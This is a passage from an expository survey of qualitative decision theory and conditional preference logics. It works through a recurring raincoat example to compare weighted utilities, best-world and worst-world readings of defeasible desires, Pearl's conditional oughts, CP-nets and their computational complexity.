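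The raincoat example shows the limit of such splitting. Suppose the utility of a world were the sum of a number for the rain and a number for the coat. S2 and S3 each compare two worlds with the same weather, so the number for the rain cancels. S2 then requires "coat" to have a higher number than "no coat", and S3 requires the reverse, so no pair of numbers can satisfy both. If the two desires are weak, "coat" and "no coat" must have equal numbers, and the agent is indifferent to coats in all weather.

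Rain and coat therefore have to stay in one cluster. The gains and losses avoid the difficulty because they attach numbers to combinations such as "rain and no coat". If R is 1 in the rain and 0 in the dry, and C is 1 with a coat and 0 without, the losses total −5R − C + 4RC and the gains total 3 − 3R − C + 4RC. No sum over single atoms can produce the RC term, whose coefficient, 4, is the combined weight of S2 and S3. Apart from a constant, the two formulas differ only in the coefficient of R.

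### Packing before the forecast is certain

S1, S2 and S3 can rank all four worlds without determining whether the agent should take a coat when the weather is uncertain. Bacchus and Grove (1996) raise this objection to theories that only rank worlds in *Utility Independence in a Qualitative Decision Theory*.

Suppose the chance of rain is 40 per cent, and she must put on the coat, or leave it at home, before she knows. Decision theory usually recommends the option with the higher *expected utility*, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. With weights of 2, 3 and 1, counted as losses, the calculation is:

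- coat: 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × (−1) = −1.4
- no coat: 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × 0 = −2.0

She should take the coat. If S2 has weight 1 instead of 3, rain-bare scores only −3, and going without a coat has an expected utility of −1.2. That is higher than the −1.4 for taking it, so she should leave the coat at home. The ranking of the worlds is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether she should take the coat.

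In general she should take the coat when the chance of rain is above w₃ / (w₂ + w₃), where w₂ and w₃ are the weights of S2 and S3. That is one quarter for the first agent and one half for the second. Neither the weight of S1 nor the choice between gains and losses affects this threshold, because the coat has no effect on the weather. The choice between gains and losses matters only to decisions that change the chance of the condition. For example, an agent who already has her coat on and is deciding whether to go outside should stay in if she counts losses and go out if she counts gains.

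The utilities that McGeachie and Doyle derive from arrows don't resolve the objection. The scores 3, 2, 1 and 0 would put the threshold at one half, but only because every step in the graph counts as 1. In his master's thesis, McGeachie sets probabilistic actions aside and makes no claims about expected utility. McGeachie and Doyle describe Bacchus and Grove's own method as numerical from the start. It takes probabilities and utilities as given and uses independence between features to reduce the calculation.

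It requires a stronger condition than preferential independence. A group of features is *utility independent* of the rest if the agent's preferences among gambles over that group stay the same whatever fixed values the other features have. Suppose a cold makes getting soaked much worse for her but doesn't change how she ranks the four worlds. Rain and coat are then preferentially independent of the cold but not utility independent of it, because with a cold she should take the coat at a lower chance of rain.

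One reply to Bacchus and Grove is to add the missing information in a coarse form. Van der Torre and Weydert combine desires with *defaults*, which are rough statements of what is normally the case, and calculate the expected utilities of actions from both. Defaults replace probabilities, much as weighted desires replace a full utility function.

Other researchers try to use only rankings. Hélène Fargier and Patrice Perny (1999) describe a "qualitative utility", due to Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, that uses only the order of the outcomes and the relative likelihood of events. It still assumes that the two scales are *commensurable*, so that one can compare how likely an event is with how good an outcome is. To avoid that assumption, some models compare actions only by their results in the most plausible circumstances. At a 40 per cent chance of rain, dry weather is the more plausible case,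 so such a model recommends leaving the coat at home, even if getting soaked would put the agent in hospital.

A third possibility is to ask the agent for a few numbers. McGeachie (2007), in *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences*, adds statements such as "colour is five times as important as price" to ceteris paribus preferences. He takes this to mean that utility rises five times as fast with improvements in colour as with improvements in price. A similar statement that S2 matters three times as much as S3 would put the raincoat threshold at one quarter, provided that the ratio also reflects how the agent weighs risks. She could then pack for any forecast. She would still need a weight for S1 and a choice between gains and losses to decide whether to go out in the rain.

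## Conditional desires that allow exceptions

Weights and probabilities help the agent pack for an uncertain forecast, but they don't handle exceptions to S2, such as a rainy day on which she is about to swim. Because a restricted desire must also hold under every narrower condition, she would have to list all such exceptions in advance. People usually state a general desire instead and mention exceptions as they come up, and they don't think an exception retracts the original statement.

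A desire is *defeasible* if a desire with a more specific condition can override it without contradicting it. The logics of defeasible desire that appeared from 1993 on differ mainly in which of the worlds satisfying a desire's condition they compare.

### The best worlds where the condition holds

Craig Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, looks only at the best ones. He writes I(p | r), read "ideally p, given r", when p is true in all the best worlds that have r. His full definition makes I(p | r) true in either of two cases:

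- r is true in no world;
- there is a world w with r such that p is true in every r-world at least as good as w.

The second clause does not require a best r-world to exist. If lottery prizes had no upper limit, no winning world would be best, but "ideally I am a millionaire, given that I win" could still be true, because p holds for all prizes above a certain size. With finitely many worlds and a complete order, which Boutilier assumes, the clause is equivalent to the simpler definition. He calls his logic QDT, for qualitative decision theory.

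In the four-world example, I(coat | rain) requires rain-coat ≻ rain-bare. A tie won't do, because rain-bare would then be one of the best rain worlds. The dry worlds don't enter into it. So far this is just the strict form of the restricted reading, and the difference appears only when several worlds satisfy the condition. Suppose that on a rainy day the agent either walks or swims, and ranks the possibilities like this:

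walk with a coat ≻ swim without a coat ≻ swim with a coat ≻ walk without a coat

The restricted reading of S2 fails because a coat makes the swim worse. Its best-world reading holds because the best rainy world has a coat. "Ideally no coat, given rain and a swim" also holds, because the better of the two rainy worlds with a swim has no coat. The strengthening theorem therefore doesn't apply to the best-world reading, and an agent can want p given r but not-p given both r and s.

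Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. In Boutilier's example, someone can, without contradiction, prefer coffee, prefer tea if the coffee urn is empty and coffee would be delayed, and prefer coffee if it is also late at night.

### What an exception implies

On the best-world reading, the two sentences together entail the unwelcome conclusion "if it rains, ideally I don't swim". If S2 holds, every best rainy world has a coat. If one of those worlds also included a swim, it would be one of the best worlds with rain and a swim, and those have no coat. So none of the best rainy worlds includes a swim. Boutilier lists the general rule among his theorems, and it applies even if the agent is merely indifferent to coats when she swims.

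Suppose someone's favourite activity is swimming in the rain, but she wants a coat on every rainy walk. In her best rainy world, she swims without a coat, so S2 is false of her. The best-world reading handles exceptions only when they are unwelcome. In the coffee example, it also implies that when the urn is empty, ideally it isn't late at night.

It also follows that anything an ideal implies is itself ideal. If p is true in all the best worlds, so is "p or q", whatever q is. In *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals* (1993), Boutilier discusses the standard example, in which "ideally you help X" entails "ideally you help X or kill X". He replies that the second sentence only describes the best situations and doesn't recommend a way of reaching them.

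That reply is fair, but it limits how a planner can use such sentences. "Ideally I wear the left shoe" is true of someone who would rather go barefoot than wear only one shoe, because in their best world they wear both. A planner can't safely act on that sentence alone, since it might put on only the left shoe, which the person likes less than going barefoot.

### Three rankings instead of one

Applied to the whole raincoat example, the best-world reading turns S1 into the claim that the best of all four worlds is dry. S2 and S3 rank the two rain worlds and the two dry worlds as before. Dry-bare must then come first, and three strict rankings remain:

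- dry-bare ≻ dry-coat ≻ rain-coat ≻ rain-bare
- dry-bare ≻ rain-coat ≻ dry-coat ≻ rain-bare
- dry-bare ≻ rain-coat ≻ rain-bare ≻ dry-coat

The restricted reading left only the first ranking, because the ceteris paribus form of S1 also compared the two worlds with a coat. Under the reading that allows exceptions, an agent who would rather be rained on in a coat than wear one when it isn't raining still counts as wanting to stay dry. If that is not what she meant, S1 can be stated using Boutilier's stronger form, strict preference, under which every world with p is better than every world without it. This restores the single ranking, but it is the all-against-all reading again and leaves little room for a second desire of the same kind.

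In his 1993 paper, Boutilier analyses a puzzle about obligation with the same structure. Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother. If she buys it, she ought to call ahead, and if she doesn't, she ought not to call. Buying the ticket corresponds to staying dry, and calling corresponds to going without a coat. Boutilier observes that these sentences don't determine how bad it is to buy the ticket and not call, the counterpart of dry-coat. The overlap with obligation is expected, because he proves that the conditional part of his logic coincides with systems that Bengt Hansson and David Lewis had designed for conditional duties.

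S1 and S3 together also entail that, ideally, the agent wears no coat, since the best world is dry-bare. Doyle and colleagues had concluded that she desires neither to wear a coat nor to go without one. A program that treated "ideally no coat" as an instruction would send her out without a coat on a rainy day, even if it had been told about the rain, because the ideal would not change. Boutilier therefore has the program work out what is ideal *given all the information it has*. If that information includes rain, the ideal is to wear a coat.

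### Worlds that the desires leave open

Allowing exceptions brings back a problem the strengthening theorem had solved. Suppose the program is also told that the dog has fleas. On the restricted reading, a coat in the rain is still desirable, because the condition has only become narrower. This no longer follows on the best-world reading, since fleas might be an exception, as swimming is. If a logic allows unforeseen exceptions, any new fact could be one unless the logic includes a rule for ignoring irrelevant facts.

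Boutilier takes his rule from System Z, which Judea Pearl designed for reasoning about what is normally true. It ranks every world as high as the stated sentences allow. Nothing suggests that fleas are bad, so worlds with fleas rank as high as the same worlds without them, and the coat remains ideal. In the raincoat example, System Z produces:

dry-bare ≻ dry-coat ~ rain-coat ≻ rain-bare

Only dry-bare violates nothing. Dry-coat violates S3 and rain-coat violates S1, so each ranks one level lower. Rain-bare ranks one level below them because of S2. In this ranking, a needless coat is as bad as rain, although the agent never compared the two.

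Boutilier points out that the method fails to count violations of equal priority. Suppose the agent also wants a dog without fleas. Wearing a coat to walk an infested dog on a dry day then ranks no lower than wearing one to walk a clean dog, so once she is wearing the needless coat, the ranking doesn't favor treating the dog.

The completion rule also ranks worlds outside the condition, which the best-world reading alone does not. Given only S2, System Z ranks both dry worlds equal to rain-coat and puts only rain-bare below them. S2 produced the same ranking when read as a pure loss of utility. A program using this ranking would send the agent to a shelter if no coat were available, though only the completion rule supports that choice.

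### Equal, ideal and normal

Doyle and Wellman's comparison of Danes with Sicilians allows exceptions, just as a claim about what is normal does. Their formal definition of "other things being equal" is stricter, because a single pair of equivalent worlds ranked the wrong way refutes a preference. Any exception therefore has to be written into the condition or the equivalence relation.

The best-world reading follows neither pattern. It leaves out swims in the rain because they are worse than a walk in a coat, however often they happen. For "normally" to mean what usually happens, the logic needs a second ranking of worlds, by how normal they are, which QDT keeps separate from the ranking by preference. An agent can assume by default that the weather will be as it normally is, and take as its goals whatever is true in the best worlds compatible with those beliefs.

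Boutilier shows how the logic can express two strategies for an agent whose beliefs leave the weather open, the cautious maximin and the hopeful maximax. Maximin picks the action whose worst outcome is best. With the raincoat agent's full ranking, that means taking the coat, because rain-bare is the worst outcome overall. Maximax picks the action whose best outcome is best, which means leaving the coat at home, because dry-bare is the best outcome overall. Neither strategy weighs how unlikely an outcome is against how bad it is, since Boutilier treats the two scales as incomparable.

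### What an agent ought to do

Judea Pearl had combined the two scales a year earlier. *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (Pearl 1993) interprets "you ought to do A if C" as the claim that, after observing C, the expected utility of doing A is *much* higher than that of not doing it.

He measures both quantities in orders of magnitude. Each world has a surprise rank of 0 if it is a serious possibility, 1 if it would be surprising, 2 if it would be even more surprising, and so on. A surprise rank of k stands for a probability of roughly εᵏ, where ε is a very small number. Utilities also have ranks, with −1 standing for a loss of about 1/ε and −2 for a loss of about 1/ε², so one step of surprise cancels one step of utility.

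Each bad outcome in a situation has a score, which is the size of its loss rank minus its surprise rank. The largest of these scores, or 0 if none is positive, is n⁻, and n⁺ is calculated from the good outcomes in the same way. The situation's rating is n⁺ − n⁻, unless the two are equal and positive. In that case the rating is ambiguous, because the agent faces both serious danger and great opportunity. "You ought to do A if C" is true when the situation is rated higher after the agent does A than if the agent leaves things alone.

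Pearl tests this on the sentence "if it is cloudy, you ought to take an umbrella". Rain is a serious possibility when it is cloudy and has surprise rank 1 when it is clear. Being in the rain without an umbrella has utility rank −1, and every other situation has utility rank 0.

- *Cloudy, taking the umbrella:* the bad outcome can't occur, so the rating is 0.
- *Cloudy, leaving it to chance:* the bad outcome is a serious possibility, so the rating is −1.

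The advice to take the umbrella is therefore correct. On a clear day the loss of 1 and the surprise of 1 cancel, both ratings are 0, and the advice no longer holds. But if getting soaked would put the agent in hospital, with utility rank −2, the formula gives 2 − 1 = 1 for the bad outcome even on a clear day, so she ought to take the umbrella in any weather. A model based only on the most plausible weather would not give this result.

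The method also supports "if it is cloudy and you have no umbrella, you ought to stop the rain". Pearl calls this useless advice and says that information about what the agent can control belongs in the causal part of the model.

### Exceptions that come from information

That causal part is a graph showing which facts directly influence which others. Pearl uses it to explain how an "ought" can reverse even though the agent's preferences stay the same. In his example, one robot complains that a room is too dark, and another tells it to push the light switch up. The first replies that the switch is already up, so the second tells it to push it down.

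Both pieces of advice are based on the same preference for light. At first, the most likely explanation for the dark is that a normal switch is down, so pushing it up should turn on the light. If the switch turns out to be up, the only explanation left is that it is abnormal and works the other way round. Pearl assumes that things stay as they are unless something changes them, so the switch is still abnormal after the robot moves it, and pushing it down will turn on the light.

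In the swimming case, the agent's comparison of coats changes with the circumstances, while in the switch case only her information changes. A program that stored "push the switch up if it is dark" as a desire would have to record an exception unrelated to what anyone wants.

Pearl concludes that logics of preference and obligation cannot succeed if they consider desirability alone. Whether an agent ought to do A given C also depends on how likely each result of A is, and on whether she found C to be true or made it true. He argues that most principles in that literature, including von Wright's, fail under some combination of beliefs and causal relations. A few survive, such as the *sure-thing principle*: if an agent ought to do A given C and also given not-C, she ought to do A without checking whether C is true. His argument is strong against a logic that tells agents how to act, but weaker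 against the 1991 logic, which ranks outcomes and leaves the choice of action to a planner.

Pearl's account makes sense of "If I am standing in the rain, I want to be out of it", which the restricted reading trivialised. Observing rain excludes all dry worlds, but stepping inside makes them possible again as results. Pearl makes the same point about the light, which is off when the robot observes it and on after the robot acts. His conditionals can therefore compare worlds inside the condition with worlds outside it. They don't help to construct the agent's ranking, though, because Pearl starts from a ranking of all worlds and calculates which oughts are true.

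### Desires with degrees

The following year, Sek-Wah Tan and Pearl turned from oughts to stated desires. *Qualitative Decision Theory* (Tan and Pearl 1994) uses sentences of the form "desire α by ε degrees if β", where ε is now a degree of preference instead of a tiny probability. The paper refines one from earlier the same year, whose semantics is close to the restricted reading. That semantics compares β-worlds that differ on α and agree on every atomic statement irrelevant to α, and does not rank worlds outside β.

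The degrees make it possible to state that having a coat in the rain matters more than not having one in dry weather, which S2 and S3 gave no way to state in the packing example. In the earlier paper, Tan and Pearl prove that with such degrees the language can represent every preference ranking of worlds.

Like the restricted reading, the earlier semantics can't accommodate the woman who loves to swim in the rain. The refined version lets the more specific desire override the general one. If overriding means only that the general desire no longer applies to swimming, neither sentence compares swimming with walking. She could accept both, which the best-world reading did not allow.

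The program uses beliefs to answer queries such as "would you prefer σ₁ over σ₂, given φ?" Fargier and Perny class Tan and Pearl's work, along with Boutilier's, among the models that compare actions by their results in the most plausible circumstances. But Tan and Pearl's refinement also considers surprising worlds if they are extremely good or extremely bad, so a small chance of ending up in hospital can again be a reason to take a coat.

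### Beliefs inside the desire

Tan and Pearl introduce beliefs only with the query, whereas Lang, van der Torre and Weydert (2003), in *Hidden Uncertainty in the Logical Representation of Desires*, build them into the meaning of the desire. They use the same two rankings as QDT, but "p if r" holds when the best of the *most normal* worlds with r and p are better than the most normal worlds with r and not p. If all worlds are equally normal, this is the best-world reading.

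If most people outdoors in the rain are walking, with or without a coat, S2 compares walking in a coat with walking without one. The desire "No coat if it rains and I swim" compares swimming in a coat with swimming without one. These comparisons don't determine whether swimming itself is desirable.

But the comparison changes if someone out in the rain without a coat is normally about to swim. S2 then compares a walk in a coat with a swim without one, so the two sides differ in more than the coat. A keen swimmer rejects S2, although she still wants a coat on every rainy walk. Someone who doesn't know what the speaker considers normal can't tell which worlds the speaker is comparing.

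S1 depends on the agent's beliefs in the same way. If she normally wears a coat in the rain and no coat in dry weather, S1 ranks dry-bare above rain-coat, and the three sentences together allow the same three rankings as Boutilier's reading. If she normally goes without a coat in all weather, S1 requires only that dry-bare rank above rain-bare, and the three sentences allow five rankings. S2 alone still does not constrain the dry worlds, because it compares only rainy worlds.

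### The worst worlds where the condition holds

Didier Dubois, Emiliano Lorini and Henri Prade start from the opposite end. Dubois, Lorini and Prade, in *A possibility theory-based approach to desire change*, observe that someone who would be satisfied with "coffee or tea" would be satisfied with coffee and satisfied with tea. To desire something, on their view, is to find every situation in which it is true satisfactory. They give each world w a degree of desirability δ(w), and define the desirability of a sentence as that of the worst world in which it is true:

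Δ(p) = the smallest δ(w) among worlds w with p

In possibility theory, a framework for graded uncertainty and preference that uses minima and maxima instead of sums, Δ is a *guaranteed possibility* measure. Desires defined by Δ extend to logically stronger sentences, whereas ideals extend to weaker ones. A desire to help X therefore no longer entails a desire to help X or kill X, because the worst way to make "help X or kill X" true is terrible. But a desire for p extends to "p and q" for every q, including unpleasant ones.

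*Nonmonotonic Desires* (Dubois, Lorini and Prade, 2014) allows exceptions by weakening the condition for "p if r". It requires only that Δ(r and p) be greater than Δ(r and not p). This compares the worst r-worlds with p to the worst r-worlds without p, ignoring worlds outside r.

In the raincoat example, S2 and S3 again rank each pair of worlds that have the same weather. S1 requires the worst dry world, dry-coat, to be better than the worst rain world, rain-bare. Three strict rankings satisfy all three sentences, as on the best-world reading, but they are not the same three. Rain-bare must come last, and rain-coat can be anywhere above it, including first.

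The definition can express wishes that the 1991 logic could not handle, such as wanting one car at Ann and Bill's picnic but preferring two to none. Dubois and colleagues work through an abstract case of the same form, in which an agent desires each of two things but, when she has one, desires not to have the other. The constraints are consistent, and they rank having exactly one above having both, and having both above having neither.

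Under this definition, exceptions again have an unstated implication. Suppose S2 holds and the agent wants no coat if it rains and she swims. The worst rainy world without a coat is then worse than every rainy world with one. Every rainy swim without a coat is better than some rainy swim with one, so it is also better than that worst world. The worst world must therefore be a walk, and every rainy swim is better than it. By the same definition, she desires to swim if it rains, whereas the best-world reading implied that she ideally does not swim if it rains.

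Both conclusions can be true of an ordinary swimmer, as they are in the earlier ranking of walks and swims, where the best and worst rainy outings are both walks. But a program that used either conclusion as a reason to encourage or prevent a swim would be acting on something she never told it.

### Two ways to fill the same gaps

When the stated desires allow more than one ranking, Dubois and colleagues assume that the agent desires no situation more than she has said she does. They call this *maximal specificity*, although it concerns the ranking as a whole, not which condition is more specific. This assumption gives each world the lowest degree that the constraints permit, while System Z gives each world the highest rank they permit.

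The two rules agree for S1, S2 and S3, and both rank dry-coat and rain-coat equally, between dry-bare and rain-bare. They disagree about the swimmer if the program has only the sentences "coat if it rains" and "no coat if it rains and I swim".

| World | System Z, with best worlds | Maximal specificity, with worst worlds |
|---|---|---|
| any dry world | top | bottom |
| rain, walk with a coat | top | middle |
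| rain, swim without a coat | middle | top |
| rain, swim with a coat | bottom | middle |
| rain, walk without a coat | middle | bottom |

Both columns give the expected answers about coats. Dubois and colleagues answer such questions with a procedure that first gives each desire a level. The exception has a higher level than the general desire, and when the context makes them conflict, the procedure keeps only desires above the level of the conflict. Given only the rain, it recommends a coat; when the swim is added, it recommends no coat. Dubois and colleagues describe the approach as preliminary and had not yet proved that the procedure always matches the definition.

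The columns differ on whether to go outside at all. A program using System Z would keep the agent dry or have her walk in a coat, while one using maximal specificity would look for rain and a place to swim. Dubois and colleagues say that a degree of 0 means indifference, not dislike, so the right-hand column puts dry days at the bottom only because the agent has expressed no desire that a dry day could satisfy.

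## Conditional preference networks

Completion rules such as System Z and maximal specificity rank worlds that the agent never compared. Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, instead require more statements from her. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues introduced them in *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (1999), and *CP-nets* (2004), a longer paper, developed the theory and algorithms. Every conditional statement in a CP-net is restricted, yet the net for the raincoat example still ranks wet worlds against dry ones.

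### One row of one table

A CP-net describes worlds by their features, each of which has a finite list of values. The user answers two questions about every feature:

1. Which other features affect her preference among its values? These are its *parents*, and the graph has an arrow from each parent to the feature.
2. For each combination of parent values, how does she rank the feature's own values, all else being equal? Her answers fill a table with one row for each combination.

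A row has the form "u: x ≻ x′", where u is a setting of the parents. Let y be any setting of all the remaining features. A preference order satisfies the row when

(u, x, y) ≻ (u, x′, y) for every y.

Both worlds in each comparison have the parent values u and differ only in x, so the row is a restricted conditional desire whose condition is "the parents have the values u". It is slightly stronger than a strict desire in the 1991 logic, because every comparison has to be strict, not just one.

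The tables can be far smaller than the ranking. For 30 binary features, each with at most three parents, they need no more than 30 × 8 = 240 rows in total.

Some restricted desires don't fit this format. For example, "If I am standing in the rain, I want to be out of it" would make rain its own parent. Exceptions also have to become parents. If the agent doesn't want a coat while swimming, then swimming becomes a parent of the coat, and the coat's table grows from two rows to four. She must also fill in a table for swimming, whereas under the best-world and worst-world readings, conclusions about swimming followed from her sentences about coats.

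### The raincoat net

The raincoat net has two features and one arrow, from rain to coat.

| Feature | Condition | Preference | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | none | out of the rain ≻ in the rain | S1 |
| Coat | in the rain | coat ≻ no coat | S2 |
| Coat | out of the rain | no coat ≻ coat | S3 |

An *improving flip* changes one feature to a value that its table ranks higher, given the current values of its parents. Starting from rain-bare, three flips lead to the best world:

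1. rain-bare to rain-coat, by S2;
2. rain-coat to dry-coat, by S1;
3. dry-coat to dry-bare, by S3.

By transitivity, the net gives the order dry-bare ≻ dry-coat ≻ rain-coat ≻ rain-bare, the same as the three sentences did on the restricted reading. Boutilier and colleagues analyse an abstract net with the same structure and find it somewhat surprising that so little information ranks all four worlds.

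A graph is *acyclic* if no path of arrows returns to its starting point. *CP-nets* proves that, in an acyclic net, one world ranks above another in every order that satisfies the net exactly when a sequence of improving flips leads from the worse world to the better one.

### Where wet and dry worlds meet

Only the second flip changes the weather, and it comes from the table for rain. In a standard CP-net every feature has a table, so a user who makes a preference depend on rain must also say whether she wants rain. Every comparison in this net between an outcome with rain and one without depends on that answer.

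In the second flip, from rain-coat to dry-coat, the agent stops violating S1 but starts violating S3, because she keeps the coat on and a different row of the coat's table now applies. Since the flip is an improvement, violating the parent's preference must be worse than violating the child's. The same holds whenever changing the parent reverses the preferred value of the child.

The net implies that S1 matters more than S3, although no one specified this priority. The implied priority can be very strong. If an agent owns ten pieces of rain gear and wants each of them when it rains and none of them otherwise, rain is a parent of all ten. A single flip leads from a rainy day with all ten to a dry day with all ten, so the net ranks the dry day higher, even though the gear is useless then and exactly right for the rainy day. To get the same ranking by adding up weighted losses, the program would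 have to give S1 more weight than all ten dry-weather desires combined.

The priority is weaker along a chain. Suppose her coat has pockets, so she wants a bag only when she isn't wearing the coat. The net now has arrows from rain to coat and from coat to bag. Boutilier and colleagues work through a chain of this form, which ranks every pair of its eight worlds except one:

- a dry day with a needless coat and a needless bag;
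- a rainy day with a coat and no bag.

The dry day violates the preferences for the coat and the bag, while the rainy day violates only the preference for staying dry. No sequence of flips connects the two days, so the net does not determine which is better.

### Do users mean the implied priority?

Anyone who accepts S1 in its ceteris paribus form has already accepted that dry-coat is better than rain-coat. The net only adds a description of that comparison as a priority. But someone who says she wants to stay out of the rain may be imagining herself properly dressed in both cases. If so, she is comparing dry-bare with rain-coat, and may never have considered dry-coat. A program could check by asking her to choose between dry-coat and rain-coat.

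Sometimes this priority is clearly wrong. Suppose an employer has three rules:

- Staff should leave the office by ten.
- If anyone stays, the burglar alarm should be off.
- If everyone leaves, the alarm should be on.

The net has the same form as the raincoat net, so when the alarm is off, it ranks an empty office above one where someone is working late. An employer who mildly dislikes late work and greatly fears burglars would disagree. Her first rule was presumably about leaving *and* setting the alarm.

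Indifference causes a different problem. Suppose the raincoat agent says that she doesn't mind whether she is in the rain, but keeps S2 and S3. If the program ties the two values of rain, all else being equal, it gets:

rain-coat ≻ rain-bare ~ dry-bare ≻ dry-coat ~ rain-coat

Rain-coat would have to be better than itself, so no preference order satisfies the net. *CP-nets* gives the abstract version of this example and says that such a user probably wants the two features to match and doesn't mean either preference to be subsidiary to the other. It suggests that a designer either merge rain and coat into one feature with four values, which the agent ranks directly, or draw arrows both ways, so that she also wants to be in the rain if she is wearing a coat. With arrows both ways, no outcome is preferred to rain-coat or to dry-bare.

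A designer could also use a looser kind of CP-net that allows missing rows, and leave the table for rain empty. The program would then have only S2 and S3, and would not compare wet worlds with dry ones. Her "I don't mind" therefore contradicts her other desires if it means the two values are tied, but not if it leaves them unranked.

*CP-nets* argues for acyclic nets mainly from experience with applications. It reports that sensible cyclic nets were hard to invent in several domains, because a cycle makes all its features equally important and people's preferences are usually not like that. This is some evidence that people treat certain features as more important than others but, as the office example illustrates, it doesn't show that they would accept the particular priorities a net implies.

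### Finding the best world

A program often needs only the best world available. For an acyclic net it can use a procedure that *CP-nets* calls the *forward sweep*:

1. List the features so that every parent comes before its children.
2. Keep any values that circumstances have already fixed.
3. Go down the list, giving each remaining feature the value that its table ranks highest for its parents' current values.

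The number of steps in the sweep is proportional to the number of features. With nothing fixed, the sweep chooses dry weather and then no coat. If the agent is stuck in the rain, the sweep chooses a coat. If she can't take her coat off, the sweep still chooses dry weather, because the coat is not a parent of rain.

This works because we can start from any world with the fixed values and go through the list, changing each free feature to its best value given its parents. Each step improves the world or leaves it unchanged, and the last world is always the one the sweep produces.

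*CP-nets* illustrates the sweep with a medical record on a screen. A physician fills in the tables for six items, including a CT image, an X-ray and written notes. The physician prefers to hide the CT image and, when it is hidden, to show the X-ray with its regions marked and hide the latest notes. If a viewer enlarges part of the CT image, the sweep keeps that choice fixed and shows the plain X-ray and a summary of the notes. The conditional rows still determine the best arrangement of the other items, even though the viewer has overruled the physician's first preference.

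The sweep can handle fixed values but not constraints that only rule out combinations. If the agent can have a coat or a bag but not both, neither feature has a fixed value. The program may then have to generate several possible worlds and compare them.

### When the tables can contradict each other

Every acyclic CP-net with strict rows is consistent, which means that at least one preference order satisfies it. The proof in *CP-nets* constructs such an order by choosing a feature with no parents and ranking all worlds with its best value above all worlds with its second-best value, and so on down. The worlds in each group differ only in the other features, which form a smaller acyclic net, so the step can be repeated.

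This order gives parents absolute priority. In the bag example, it ranks the dry day with the needless coat and bag above the well-equipped rainy day, even though another order that satisfies the network reverses them. A program that treated the constructed order as the user's own would therefore add a comparison the user did not state.

Cyclic nets can be inconsistent. Suppose a host wants Bill at dinner exactly when Ann isn't coming, and wants Ann exactly when Bill is coming. Starting with neither invited, she improves the outcome by inviting Bill, then inviting Ann, then dropping Bill, and then dropping Ann, which brings her back to the start.

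Other cycles don't make a net inconsistent. If someone would rather wear two shoes or none than only one, her net has an arrow from each shoe to the other and is still consistent. But its rows can't express that she prefers two shoes to none, because those worlds differ in two features rather than one.

Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues prove in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (2008) that testing a general CP-net for consistency is PSPACE-complete. The problem is as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and computer scientists expect it to take exponential time in the worst case.

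### Comparing two given worlds

A program might ask either of two questions about worlds w and v:

- *Ordering:* does at least one order that satisfies the net put w above v?
- *Dominance:* do all of them?

An ordering query is enough for a shop that wants to list its products in some order the customer's preferences allow. The program looks for a feature on which two products differ while agreeing on all its ancestors (its parents, their parents and so on). If one product has the better value on such a feature, some order that satisfies the preferences puts that product first. In an acyclic net, this test takes linear time and always shows that at least one of the two products can go first. The shop can therefore sort m products with n features in time proportional to nm².

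Dominance is harder because the sequence of flips may involve a detour. Suppose the agent with the pockets compares these two worlds:

- *Worse:* in the rain, no coat, with a bag.
- *Better:* out of the rain, no coat, no bag.

The better world does dominate, but the proof takes four flips: she puts on the coat, leaves the bag, gets out of the rain and takes off the coat. The coat changes twice even though it is the same in both worlds. If the program starts by moving her out of the rain, it reaches the best world of all and can go no further, because no flip from there is an improvement.

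*CP-nets* gives an algorithm that avoids such dead ends when the features are two-valued and form a tree, with at most one parent each. It repeatedly sets aside features at the bottom of the tree that already match the target, then changes a feature that can still improve and has no descendant that can. In the example, it changes the coat first.

| Form of the graph | Difficulty of dominance |
|---|---|
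| Tree | about n² steps at most |
| Polytree (no loops even if we ignore the arrows' directions) | polynomial time |
| At most one directed path between any two features | NP-complete |
| Polynomially many directed paths between any two features | NP-complete |
| Any acyclic graph | NP-hard; exact difficulty open in 2004 |
| Cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete |

The first five results come from *CP-nets* and apply to two-valued features with a fixed limit on the number of parents. The last comes from Goldsmith and colleagues. For an NP-complete problem, a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one.

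Finding a sequence of flips is a planning problem in which each row provides actions that are available only when the parents have the right values. Goldsmith and colleagues use this connection in their proofs. Planning programs needed a better language for preferences, but the most natural one requires them to solve another planning problem whenever they have to compare two outcomes.

*Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (Lukasiewicz and Malizia, 2018) studies groups in which each member has an acyclic net with two-valued features, and any dominance in a net has a reasonably short proof. Deciding whether all members prefer one outcome to another is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether a majority does. Deciding whether there is an outcome that no other outcome beats by majority is harder still, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

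### Letting more than one thing vary

Holding everything else equal leaves many pairs of worlds unranked. TCP-nets, or tradeoff-enhanced CP-nets, let the user also state that one feature is more important than another. *Introducing Variable Importance Tradeoffs into CP-Nets* introduced them, and *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* gives a fuller account. If pay is more important than hours, a better-paid job ranks above a worse-paid one whatever their hours, as long as the jobs are otherwise alike, so the well-paid job with long hours ranks above the badly paid one with short hours.

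Importance can also be conditional. A TCP-net can link two features with an undirected edge, whose table shows which feature is more important for each setting of some other features.

Both kinds can settle the pair of worlds that the bag example left open. If the agent says that rain is more important than the bag, she prefers the dry day with the needless coat and bag to the rainy day with the coat and no bag. She can't consistently say that the bag is always more important than rain, because that would rank a rainy day with a bag and no coat above a dry day with neither, and the four flips above prove the opposite. But she can say that the bag is more important *when she is wearing a coat*, which reverses the ranking of the open pair without contradicting anything else in the net.

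A TCP-net is consistent if it is acyclic in a suitably extended sense. *Introducing Variable Importance Tradeoffs into CP-Nets* left open how hard it is to test dominance in these nets.

Wilson (2004), in *Extending CP-Nets with Stronger Conditional Preference Statements*, generalises the rows themselves. His statements have the form

u: x ≻ x′ [W]

where W is a set of features that may differ freely between the two worlds. Everything outside x and W must still be equal.

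- If W is empty, the statement is an ordinary CP-net row.
- If W contains one feature, x is preferred to x′ whatever happens to that feature, as in an importance statement.
- If W contains every feature other than x and those in u, any u-world with x beats any u-world with x′. This is the all-against-all reading, confined to worlds where the condition holds.

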